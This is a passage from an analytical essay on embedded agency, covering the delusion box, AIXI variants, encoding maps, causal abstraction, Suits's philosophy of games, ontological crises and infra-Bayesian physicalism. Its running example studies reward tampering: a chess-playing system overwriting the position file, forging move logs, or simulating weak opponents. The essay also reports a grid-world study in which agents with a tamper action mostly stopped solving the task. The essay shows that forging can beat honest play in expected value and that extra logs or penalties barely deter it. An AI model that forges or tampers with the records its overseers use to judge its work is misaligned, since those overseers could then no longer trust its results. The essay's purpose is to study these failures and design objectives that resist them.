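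Small trained agents show the same pattern. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents in a grid world called DoorKey, on a bounded reward that can be satiated. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether the agent had a tamper action that reached the reward. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it. On a harder task, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20, though the researchers had predicted it would fall only to 6.

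### Letting the world compute the agent

The delusion box leaves the agent itself outside: something beyond the environment still runs its code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this in two steps. A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can change both, while an external computer runs the code. A *space-time-embedded* agent has no external computer. The environment runs it, as the physical world runs a real machine. The value of such an agent is

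```
V(π_<t) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π_<t) [γₜ u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]
```

Here πₜ is the state at time *t* of the part of the world that began as the agent's program, ρ is the designer's probability model of the universe, γ sets how much each moment counts, and *u* assigns a utility to the history. The designer chooses the initial program that maximizes V, subject to a maximum length. The equation has no separate actions, observations or rewards.

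One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it, so the best starting square is one that evolves in a way that avoids them.

Because *u* depends on physical states in this framework, we can ask about the record, but the framework doesn't determine the answer. Anyone who wanted a chess player in the Game of Life would have to write *u* as a function of cells and decide which patterns of live cells count as checkmate.

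The framework has other drawbacks. Orseau and Ring concede that it may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of action and observation that makes an agent's behaviour easy to reason about. Demski and Garrabrant object that it still relies on a super-intelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the universe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found it a better fit to the real world. But they also showed, in one logical model, that a naive agent that treats its future selves as part of the environment can put off an important task forever.

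### What the proofs cover

Many researchers assume that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Cole Wyeth wrote in a 2025 post that he could not find a solid formal proof, so he and Hutter investigated the question in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They studied the most direct repair, which they call *joint AIXI*. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn actions into observations and rewards. Joint AIXI's hypotheses cover the whole history, so it treats its own past actions as data to be explained by the same laws as its observations and rewards.

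Their very simple test environment returns whatever bit the agent has just output. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never properly learns this, because the probability it assigns to the correct history of replies shrinks towards zero as the history grows. With ordinary AIXI's predictor, the probability of the same history never falls below some fixed positive value.

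This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling them to add up to one at each step lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment in its class, even against an adversary. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

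Later work gets further with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build agents whose beliefs give some probability to each other's best strategies. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule no matter how an adversary chooses the other bits, and that it also learns computable rules with randomness. The proof constructs a second predictor that follows the rule where it applies and copies the original's forecasts everywhere else. Overall, the original can do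 worse than this second predictor by only a limited amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description, so it must eventually follow the rule.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools to agents that predict their own actions as part of a "universe" containing them. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself where standard game theory recommends betrayal.

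These proofs concern whether an agent can make good predictions about a world that contains it, and none of them involves an altered record. The delusion box raises a different problem, which is what the agent does with its predictions. A reward-seeking agent with a perfect model of its place in the world would use the box sooner, because it would be more certain that the box existed.

### When the separation holds

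The Cartesian model is false of every physical machine, but some of its errors don't matter. If no action of the system can reach the record except by a legal move, the model can leave out the record without omitting anything that affects an action's value. Meulemans and colleagues argue for the embedded view, but they accept that treating an action as an intervention from outside is correct when the agent is separate from what it models.

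The model is also far easier to use. The embedded versions of AIXI assume unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter's original choice is justified because it is difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI. An exact model allows proofs about safety. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* starts from AIXI for this reason, arguing that talk about the safety of future systems is hand-waving without a well-defined algorithm.

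Most importantly, a designer can change the machine to fit the model. A chess program can run in a process that outputs only legal moves, of which there are 20 in the starting position, while a separate process keeps the board and decides who won. The kernel benchmarks that moved their timers out of the submission's process made the same kind of change. The separation holds only if several conditions are met.

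| Condition | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Only legal moves change the record of the position | The system can write to the file, or a bug turns ordinary input into new code, as in *Super Mario World* |
| The system's output can't reach whatever computes the reward | The system shares a process with its grader, or persuades the person who sets the reward |
| The system receives only the observations in the model | It can read the grader's stored answers, or infer them from how long the grader takes |
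| Nothing in the world changes the system's code or memory | An operator retrains it, another program overwrites its memory, or its own output edits its code |
| The system plans with the designer's model | It learned its own model of consequences, which includes files and processes |

These failures are not equally serious. If only the reading condition fails, the system can copy an answer but cannot change one. If the environment can alter the system's memory, the theory loses some of its guarantees. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) shows that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. This makes the system less reliable but doesn't necessarily let it forge a win. The last condition depends on where planning takes place. It matters mainly when one of the first two has already failed, because a planner that knows about files can do little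 with them if its actions can't reach them.

Self-play breaks the separation in a different way, because the opponent is a copy of the system. This does little harm in chess, since one player's gain is the other's loss and the two copies have nothing to gain by cooperating.

The first two conditions therefore decide whether a designer can leave the records out of the model. For a program that returns one legal move to a separate referee, a short audit can show that both conditions hold, though it can't rule out that someone watching the board will respond to the program's moves. For an agent with a command line, neither condition holds, so the designer has to include both the file and the position in the model and specify how they are related.

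## Deciding which physical states count as the same position

To relate the file to the position, the designer has to choose an encoding map. If *P* is the set of possible physical states of whatever holds the game, and *S* is the set of chess positions, the map is a function

```
e : P → S ∪ {none}
```

A line of text that describes a board row with nine squares maps to "none", and so does a recipe saved under the same file name.

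Many physical states map to one position. Suppose a program stores the example position, in which White mates by moving the rook to e8, as a list of nine entries that each give a piece and its square. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so 9! = 362,880 lists stand for the same board. The operating system can put the list almost anywhere in memory. Each bit value also covers a range of physical states. A circuit might treat anything from 0.2 to 0.7 volts as 0, anything from 1.0 to 1.5 volts as 1, and voltages between those ranges as neither.

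The designer also has to decide what counts as a position. The line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation ends with two counters. One gives the number of the current move, which has no effect on play, so *e* can ignore it. The other counts the turns since the last capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw when it gets high enough. Two files that differ only in that counter show the same pieces on the same squares, but one game may be close to a claimable draw. A player can also claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the line of text doesn't record earlier positions. If that rule matters, *S* has to include the history of the game and *P* has to include something that stores it.

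These are ordinary decisions for someone who knows the program. But nothing in the definition so far rules out a ridiculous choice of *e*.

### A rock that plays chess

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the construction. From 12:00 to 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. The states it passes through in the first minute form the set *s*₁, those in the second minute form *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, can then be mapped onto the rock by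 defining A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". Over the seven minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

The same method produces a chess game. In the fastest possible checkmate, White moves two pawns badly and Black's queen mates on Black's second turn, which makes five positions including the start. If we map *s*₁ to *s*₅ onto those positions, the rock's state at 12:04 is a win for Black. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued similarly that a wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. If any map is acceptable, an objective about chess rules out nothing, because whatever the computer does counts as a win under some map.

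Chalmers replies that a map must be right about what would have happened as well as what did. If A leads to B, then an object in a physical state that stands for A must go on to a state that stands for B, however it reached the first state. The rock fails this test because a little extra sunlight at 12:03 could have sent it into a state outside *s*₄. Its map also omits transitions that never occurred. A map for a real chess program has to give the right next position for each of White's 20 legal moves in the example position, but the rock's map covers only one game, and there is no way to enter a different move.

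This defeats Putnam's construction as he gave it, but Chalmers shows that simple additions repair much of it. Any object that contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays where someone sets it) implements every automaton that takes no input. For automata with input, an object that has a dial and a memory of every input so far implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, a device that always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows.

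A notebook in which someone writes down each chess move is such a memory. It records every input, and the moves so far determine the position, so there is a map from notebooks to positions that is correct for every legal game. Players do treat a written list of moves as a record of the game. But this map has to replay the game to find out where the pieces are, so it must contain the rules of chess, whereas any text could be written in the notebook. Reading an array of 64 squares takes only a table of piece codes. A designer can therefore check how much of the chess computation any proposed *e* has to do itself.

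Chalmers's own solution requires the abstract machine's state to have several components, each in its own physical region, and the map to hold for every combination of them. A board of 64 squares fits this well. A system that merely recorded everything could still pass, but each component would have to record the previous values of all the others. With three components, the system would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Such false implementations are logically possible but too big to build. Chalmers notes that the requirement may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves data around. On such a computer, the square e8 may have no fixed region. He leaves both problems open.

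In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. This matters to designers who work from logs, because the log of a finished game is a trace, and a process can produce that log whether or not it could have handled a different move.

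### One circuit, two functions

Several conflicting maps can pass Chalmers's test for the same machine. For example, some electronic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high, but nothing in the circuit determines whether high voltage means "true" or "false".

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with high = true | Reading with low = true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
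| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND if high counts as true, and OR if low does. Both readings are correct for every possible input, so asking what would have happened can't decide between them. Some circuits avoid this problem, such as an inverter, which swaps high and low and so computes NOT either way. But Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical behaviour does not determine which function it computes.

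The choice of labels can reverse what a system should do to meet its objective. Suppose eight wires hold a score as a binary number, with high voltage as 1, and the program adds one for each win. After 200 wins, the voltages represent 200. If low voltage is 1 instead, the same voltages represent 255 − 200 = 55, and the next win lowers the score to 54. A system that maximises the score should therefore try to win under the first labelling but avoid ever winning again under the second.

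In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that a circuit's computational description is complete once someone has specified what the circuit does at each voltage, which would leave nothing to settle here. That seems right for describing the circuit. A designer could also remove the ambiguity from the objective by writing it in voltages, telling the system which wires to drive high. But that objective would be about the record rather than the score, which can't be specified without labels for what the voltages represent.

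Chess has its own version of the two labellings. If we swap the colours of all the pieces and flip the board top to bottom, every legal move is still legal. So there is a second map, *e′*, under which the example position has a black rook on e8 about to give mate on e1. This map correctly describes every move the program could make from there, but under it Black wins. The only reason to reject *e′* is the convention that White moves first, since under *e′* Black would open every game. If a program only solved positions from the middle of a game, nothing in its operation would show which side had won.

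Shagrir holds in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what a system's states represent determines which mathematical function it computes. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal where necessary to the function the system serves in its wider surroundings to settle what it computes. A designer can use either approach. If the eight wires drive a scoreboard, the correct labelling is the one under which people read the scoreboard correctly. The labelling therefore depends on how people use the machine and can't be recovered from the voltages, so a designer has to write it down.

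### Intervening and mapping in either order

The modern version of Chalmers's requirement comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how some of them determine others. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a high-level model, like the game of chess, correctly summarises a low-level one, like a computer's memory. In the notation used here, with ω as the function that translates low-level interventions into high-level ones, the condition is

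```
e(machine after i) = game after ω(i)
```

for every allowed low-level intervention *i*. Intervening on the machine and then mapping the result must lead to the same place as mapping the intervention and then carrying it out in the game. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a definition of implementing a computation on this condition. They allow maps that leave some physical states without any counterpart, which is the job of "none" here.

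Beckers and Halpern add that ω should follow from the state map, because otherwise a clever choice of ω can hide real differences between models. They give two models with the same two variables. The second variable copies the first in one model and is unconnected to it in the other. If ω translates "set the first variable" into "set both variables to the same value", each model counts as a summary of the other.

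Some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. In another of their examples, 99 people vote after seeing some combination of two advertisements, and the high-level model records votes only as totals for three groups. Both models can represent running an advertisement, but the high-level model cannot represent forcing the third voter to vote yes, because that fixes one vote without determining the group's total.

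A chess program can be tested in the same way. Suppose it stores the board twice, as an array of squares and as a set of 64-bit words, and writes the result to a file. Let *e* return a position only if the two copies agree, and let the high-level model allow only moves.

| Intervention on the machine | What *e* gives afterwards | What the game gives | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "rook e1 to e8" to the program | Rook on e8, Black mated | Rook on e8, Black mated | Yes |
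| Send an illegal move, which the program rejects | The old position | The old position | Yes |
| Write a rook into the array's slot for e8 | None | No move does this | No |
| Overwrite both copies with the mated position | Rook on e8, Black mated | Nobody has moved | No |
| Write "White won" to the results file | The old position, with a win recorded | The game is still going | No |

For moves sent through the program, the condition must hold in every position and for every legal move. This is demanding, but a correct program meets it. Direct writes break the condition, even if the map reads only the array. Suppose someone changes just the array to show the mated position with Black to move. The map then gives checkmate, so the game should be over. But if the program works out legal moves from the 64-bit words, where the rook is still on e1, it will let Black move the king to f8 and continue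 the game.

Overwriting both copies is the hardest case, because the memory ends up exactly as a legal move would have left it. The write fails the test only because the high-level model has no intervention for it. Many chess programs have a command for setting up a position, and if the model included this command, the write would count as an instance of it. The results file raises the same problem, since "set the result to a win" is a valid intervention in any causal model that has a variable for the result. Causal abstraction can show that an action isn't a chess move, but only after the designer has listed which interventions count as moves.

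### How far the map can be stretched

A designer who has the source code can write *e* by copying the way the program itself reads the board. Nobody designed the way a trained network encodes information, so researchers have to search for a map, and the triviality problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. This holds even when the maps for inputs and outputs are fixed in advance. In an experiment, they used language models with random, untrained weights, which could not complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Their maps still matched the models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy under intervention.

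Restricting the maps to simple ones only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can blend this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping in values from a sentence about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. The paper also reports similar false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Matching under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct map.

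*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention also does not determine where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion of *constructive* abstraction requires a separate block of low-level variables for each high-level one, such as a group of memory cells for each square. Geiger and colleagues accept even very permissive maps as showing that a system implements a computation, but think a good explanation has to predict behaviour on new inputs. By that standard, a map fitted to a network on opening positions should also work in endgames.

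For a program whose code the designer knows, these constraints rule out most exotic maps. The rock's map fails for moves that nobody played, and a map that has to compute the chess itself is easy to recognise. The convention that White moves first rules out swapping the colours. The designer still has to make some choices that don't affect ordinary play: which copy counts when two disagree, how much damage a record can take before it no longer represents anything, how much of the game's history is part of the position, and which interventions count as moves.

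Those choices matter once a system can write to memory. If *e* reads a single copy of the board, one write can forge a win. If it takes the majority of three copies, a single flipped bit like the one in Schaerbeek doesn't change the position, but a system that can write to two copies can set the position. If *e* requires all the copies to agree, a system must change all of them to forge a win, but a losing system can corrupt just one to turn a lost position into "none". Whether this helps the system depends on the value the objective assigns to "none", which the map does not determine.

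## Writing an objective about the game and not its record

An encoding map turns physical states into positions. A system also needs an objective, which assigns a value to what happens. Small changes in the objective's wording can determine whether the system plays chess or edits the file.

Suppose a system has White in a poor position. It can write to the file that holds the position and to a log that lists the moves. It has three options:

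1. Play on. The system wins with probability 0.3.
2. Overwrite the file with a position in which Black is mated. This succeeds with probability 0.9.
3. Overwrite the file and also add invented moves to the log that lead to the mate. Falsifying the log succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the file, so both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If overwriting the file fails, the system gets no second chance to win. Each of the first three objectives below is worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected value of each option.

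| Objective | Play on | Overwrite the file | Overwrite file and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The file shows a win | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (b) The file shows a win, and every change to it was in fact a legal move | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) The file shows a win, and the log lists every change as a legal move | 0.3 | 0 | 0.72 |
| (d) The value of chess's opening position under perfect play | *v* | *v* | *v* |

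Under (a), the system overwrites the file in any position where its chance of an honest win is below 0.9. Because a forged file can match an earned one bit for bit, the value has to depend on the history. If *x*ₜ is the physical state at step *t*, *m*ₜ is the event that produced it, and *e* is the encoding map, then objective (b) is

```
u(history) = 1   if e(x_T) is a win and every mₜ is a legal move in e(xₜ₋₁)
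u(history) = 0   otherwise
```

Objective (c) looks almost the same, but it replaces a fact about events with a second record. Adding more logs would reduce the chance of successful forgery only slowly. With *k* independent logs, each as easy to falsify as the first, forging everything succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8ᵏ. It takes five logs to bring this probability below 0.3, the chance of winning honestly, and ten if that chance is only 0.1. Logs on one machine are also rarely independent, because whatever lets a program write to one will often let it write to the rest.

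Objective (b) needs no log because the system applies it to the history its own model predicts. A forged log might deceive a later reader, but the model the system uses to plan the forgery also predicts that no player will have made the logged moves. This works only if the model represents moves and edits as different events and the designer can write the objective directly. Reward code has to read something, so training can at best reward (c), and the designer has to hope that the system learns (b) from it.

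Objective (d) is purely about chess. With perfect play from both sides, the opening position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and no action can change which. A system with this objective therefore has no reason to play on, edit the file or do anything else. Similarly, in mathematics, "this theorem is true" has the same value whether or not anyone proves it. An objective that gives a reason to act has to be about an event, such as producing a proof, and events are physical.

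Under objective (b), White still gets nothing for an honest win if the power fails before the program records the mate, or if even one bit flips by accident during the game. A better condition leaves out the file and requires that the two players made a series of legal moves that ended in mate. The file is then only evidence about the game. The numbers in the table stay the same.

The other gap is that a system could replace the opposing program with one that plays badly, or slow it down until its time runs out. Every change to the position would still be a legal move. So the history has to include how the opponent chose its moves. For example, the objective could require that they be the moves the original program would have chosen with its full time and memory.

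### Rules that define a move

In 1955 the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways of thinking about rules, which may help explain why a forged checkmate should be worth nothing even though it leaves the same position as a real one. A rule can summarize past decisions, which is useful because similar cases keep coming up. Someone who follows such a rule may set it aside in an unusual case. Other rules define a practice, and some actions exist only within that practice. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a bat alone, but nobody can steal a base or strike out unless there is a game of baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, people would take it as a joke.

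A system with objective (a) might make only legal moves for years, but for that system legality is a rule of the first kind. Legal moves are usually the way to get a win into the file, but a system with write access can put one there directly. Under objective (b), legality is part of what a win is, so writing the code for a rook into the memory slot for e8 is not a chess move, just as running to second base in an empty park is not a play in baseball.

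The philosopher Bernard Suits applied this idea to winning. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) says that winning at poker means increasing one's money using only the means that the rules permit. Suits (1973) notes that a long-distance runner can truthfully give three purposes for entering a race: to take part, to win, and to cross the finish line ahead of the others. A runner who crosses the line first by taking a shortcut has not won. Crossing the line first corresponds to objective (a), and winning to (b).

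In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defines playing a game as pursuing a state of affairs using only the means the rules permit. The rules must forbid more efficient means, and the players must accept the rules because they make the activity possible. On this view, cheats cannot win, because they are not playing. Futility Closet's *Out of Bounds* (2016) quotes his reasoning: "If the rules are broken, the original end becomes impossible of attainment."

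The philosophy blog post *Are video games counter-examples to Suits' definition of 'game'?* (2014) questions the condition that a game's rules forbid more efficient means. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the rules of golf forbid it. Many video games seem to have no such shortcut to forbid, since the code leaves it out. A chess program that can only return legal moves also has no shortcut, so (a) and (b) recommend the same play for it. Once a system can edit the file, the shortcut exists and the objective has to exclude it.

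The best-known objections to Suits come from sport. *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports* (MacRae, 2023) discusses two from 1981. Oliver Leaman argued that cheats follow most of the rules, because they want to stay in the game and gain an advantage through it. Craig Lehman gave the example of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher whom many fans suspected of throwing illegal spitballs. If Suits and the fans were both right, no one ever played baseball when Perry pitched, which Lehman thought absurd.

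MacRae agrees that cheats can win at sports, but rejects the explanation that they can because they break only a few rules. A bank robber may also obey the law in most of what he does inside the bank. MacRae thinks the answer depends on how the rules treat a forbidden act. Courts ignore a claim based on an invalid will, but they punish someone who forges a signature on a will. Chess rules specify every permissible move, so a forbidden move is void and Suits's argument holds. In hockey, holding a faster opponent is a foul, which is penalized but still part of the game. Officials miss some fouls, so cheats sometimes win.

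MacRae's distinction supports (b) for chess, although a person can officially win a game after making an illegal move. In rapid tournaments with few arbiters, an illegal move stands if neither the opponent nor an arbiter objects before the opponent has moved. A designer who copied this rule into an objective would reward a system for illegal moves that nobody notices, so (b) should be stricter than the rules of some tournaments.

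A designer could also treat editing as a foul and subtract a penalty when the log shows it. In the example, overwriting both records would then be worth 0.9 minus 0.2 times the penalty. The system would still overwrite them unless the penalty was worth more than three wins.

### When the system's concepts change

Objective (b) uses terms like "move" and "player", which have to correspond to something in the system's model of the world. That model may change. A system might start with a model that contains only chess positions and later learn that it runs on a computer. Its new model would contain memory cells and processes, but its old objective assigns no values to them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model.

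AIXI avoids such crises because its objective concerns only its reward signal, which it receives regardless of what it believes about the world. But this objective leaves AIXI free to manipulate the signal, so de Blanc proposes translating the objective instead.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The translation works like this:

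1. Choose a function φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second function that translates in the other direction.
2. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the two models' observations as well.
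3. Adjust both functions to make the total mismatch as small as possible. De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one probability distribution becomes a worse approximation of another and is infinite if it rules out something that can happen.
4. Give each new state the average value of the old states to which φ assigns it.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its first model of the corridor has four locations, and its new model has five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a sensible translation between the two models. Each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. The new middle location is split about equally between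 the two old middle locations.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also handles forged records poorly. Suppose the old model of a chess agent has two states, "won" and "not won", and the agent observes only the file, which shows a win only in the "won" state. The new model adds a third state, "forged", in which the file shows a win that nobody earned. If φ mapped "forged" entirely to "not won", the old model would give zero probability to what the agent sees there, and the mismatch would be infinite. So φ has to give "won" some weight in the forged state, which counts a forged win as at least partly a win. With the probabilities in the example above, the agent would overwrite the file if that weight was more than a third. The designer would have to build the difference between winning and forging into the original model, or give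 the agent an observation that differs between them.

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the problem of changing concepts well known with a deliberately simple goal. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), he asks how to specify an agent with vast computing power that would create as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because physics defines it precisely as carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms.

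*Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, separates two difficulties. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and may not know how the agent's model represents them. The page illustrates the first with AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible classical atoms. When this agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation it has left is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It is unclear what the agent would do, but we have no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamonds.

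Even a successful translation requires choices that the old objective left open. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Asking its programmers would help, but the agent must still be able to identify them after the change. Arbital also suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a chess agent could identify the game as the cause of what the file shows. But an edit can also cause the file to show a win, so this works only if the agent can tell the game from the edit.

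An unsigned comment on the Arbital page argues that the problem is partly an artefact of the example, because diamond is so simple that people are tempted to write its definition into a fixed model of the world. If an agent learned what "programmer" means from experience, the same learning could update the concept when the agent's model of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of hand-written definitions, and it fits modern systems, which learn most of their concepts. But if a system learned "win" from examples in which the file was always right, then when its model improves, it could take "win" to mean either winning the game or having the file record a win. The comment accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

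### What a designer's own words refer to

Designers' concepts are part of a model too. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, things a person infers using a model of the world but doesn't directly observe, such as trees or other people's feelings. We want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy to us. But what we value isn't simply a list of physical facts, since people valued things long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

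The pointers problem is to find what these variables correspond to in the world, or in an AI system's different model of it. Some may correspond to nothing. For example, a person can care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy that wish. A variable for trees is easier to match to something, because examining one tree helps to predict others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice that pattern.

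A chess position is closer to a real thing, like a tree, than to an imaginary one, like a ghost, because a concept of legal moves helps predict how a chess computer's memory will change. A *fair* win is harder to identify in the computer's physical states. If one program plays both sides and shares its memory between them, people could disagree about whether the players were separate enough for either to win fairly.

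Wentworth also explains why asking people for their judgments may not be enough. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when the news shows mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where atrocities stay out of the news. A designer who rates games after reading the file and the log creates the same problem. The ratings depend on the designer's estimate of what happened, so they fit (c) as well as (b), and more ratings based on the same two records won't change that.

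An objective about chess still looks easier to specify than one about diamonds, because the rules of chess define every position and every win exactly, and no discovery in physics will change them. The usual reply is that chess is easy only because the designer hard-coded the ontology. A classical chess program works in an imaginary universe of 64 squares and never has to locate that universe in the physical world. A designer can't hard-code the ontology this way for an agent that has to make real diamonds.

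That reply seems right for a program that plans with a rules engine. But an agent with a command line has to find the game among files and processes, much as the diamond agent has to find carbon. New physics is less of a problem here, since we know how the agent's computer works. The designer mainly faces Arbital's second difficulty, not knowing how the agent's model represents the thing that matters. According to Arbital, that difficulty will probably come first for diamonds as well, because an agent is likely to find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

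Chess also differs from diamonds because it depends on structure, not material. Two programs playing chess inside a simulation are really playing chess, whereas a simulated diamond isn't a diamond. A chess objective can therefore survive a change in the system's beliefs about what computers are made of. But this also creates another shortcut, because a system whose objective is to win as many games as possible could simulate a weak opponent and beat it millions of times.

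### Valuing which computations run

A mathematical objective like (d) gives no reason to act because mathematical facts don't change. What a program would output is also a mathematical fact, but whether anything in the universe runs the program depends on what agents do. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) bases a theory of value on this difference, in which an agent's losses depend on which computations the physical world runs and on what they output.

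The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with uncertainty. Many guarantees about Bayesian agents, including AIXI, assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which an embedded agent can't safely assume. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says the theory was meant for analysing learning when the true environment may be missing from the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions, without treating any as more likely than the others, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

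Kosoy and Appel propose a mathematical operation, called the *bridge transform*, that an agent can use to tell which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the program's output could not have been different without something physical also being different. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, uses the example of 7 × 9. If anyone has ever worked out the product or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the universe has run this computation, because something physical depends on the answer.

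The test also works with probabilities. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the bridge transform assigns a probability of at most 0.3 to the world not running the program. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, it would be no evidence that anything ran the program. Putnam's rock fails this test because its states don't depend on how any game of chess turns out.

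For chess, a designer could define a win as a computation in which two given programs respond to each other's moves until one mates the other. Overwriting the file doesn't run that computation, because the forged position doesn't depend on how the opponent would have replied. But simulation would still work as a shortcut. In the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel construct, the best history that the world runs determines the value, so a system that secretly simulated the same match many times and won once would have nothing to gain from the official game. The designer would still have to specify which physical run of the programs counts.

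The theory avoids ontological crises because value depends on computations, so it stays defined when the agent adopts a new theory of physics. Kosoy and Appel work this out for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life and sketch it for one that wants diamonds. For diamonds, the designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, and a history containing diamonds is real if the world runs the computation that simulates it. They considered mapping each new physical theory onto the terms of the original objective, much as de Blanc does, but rejected this because it makes some absurd hypotheses too simple, for example that a constant of physics doubles when all paperclips are red. As a check, they prove that for an agent that is separate from its environment, their theory gives the same losses as the ordinary one, provided the computer doesn't simulate the agent.

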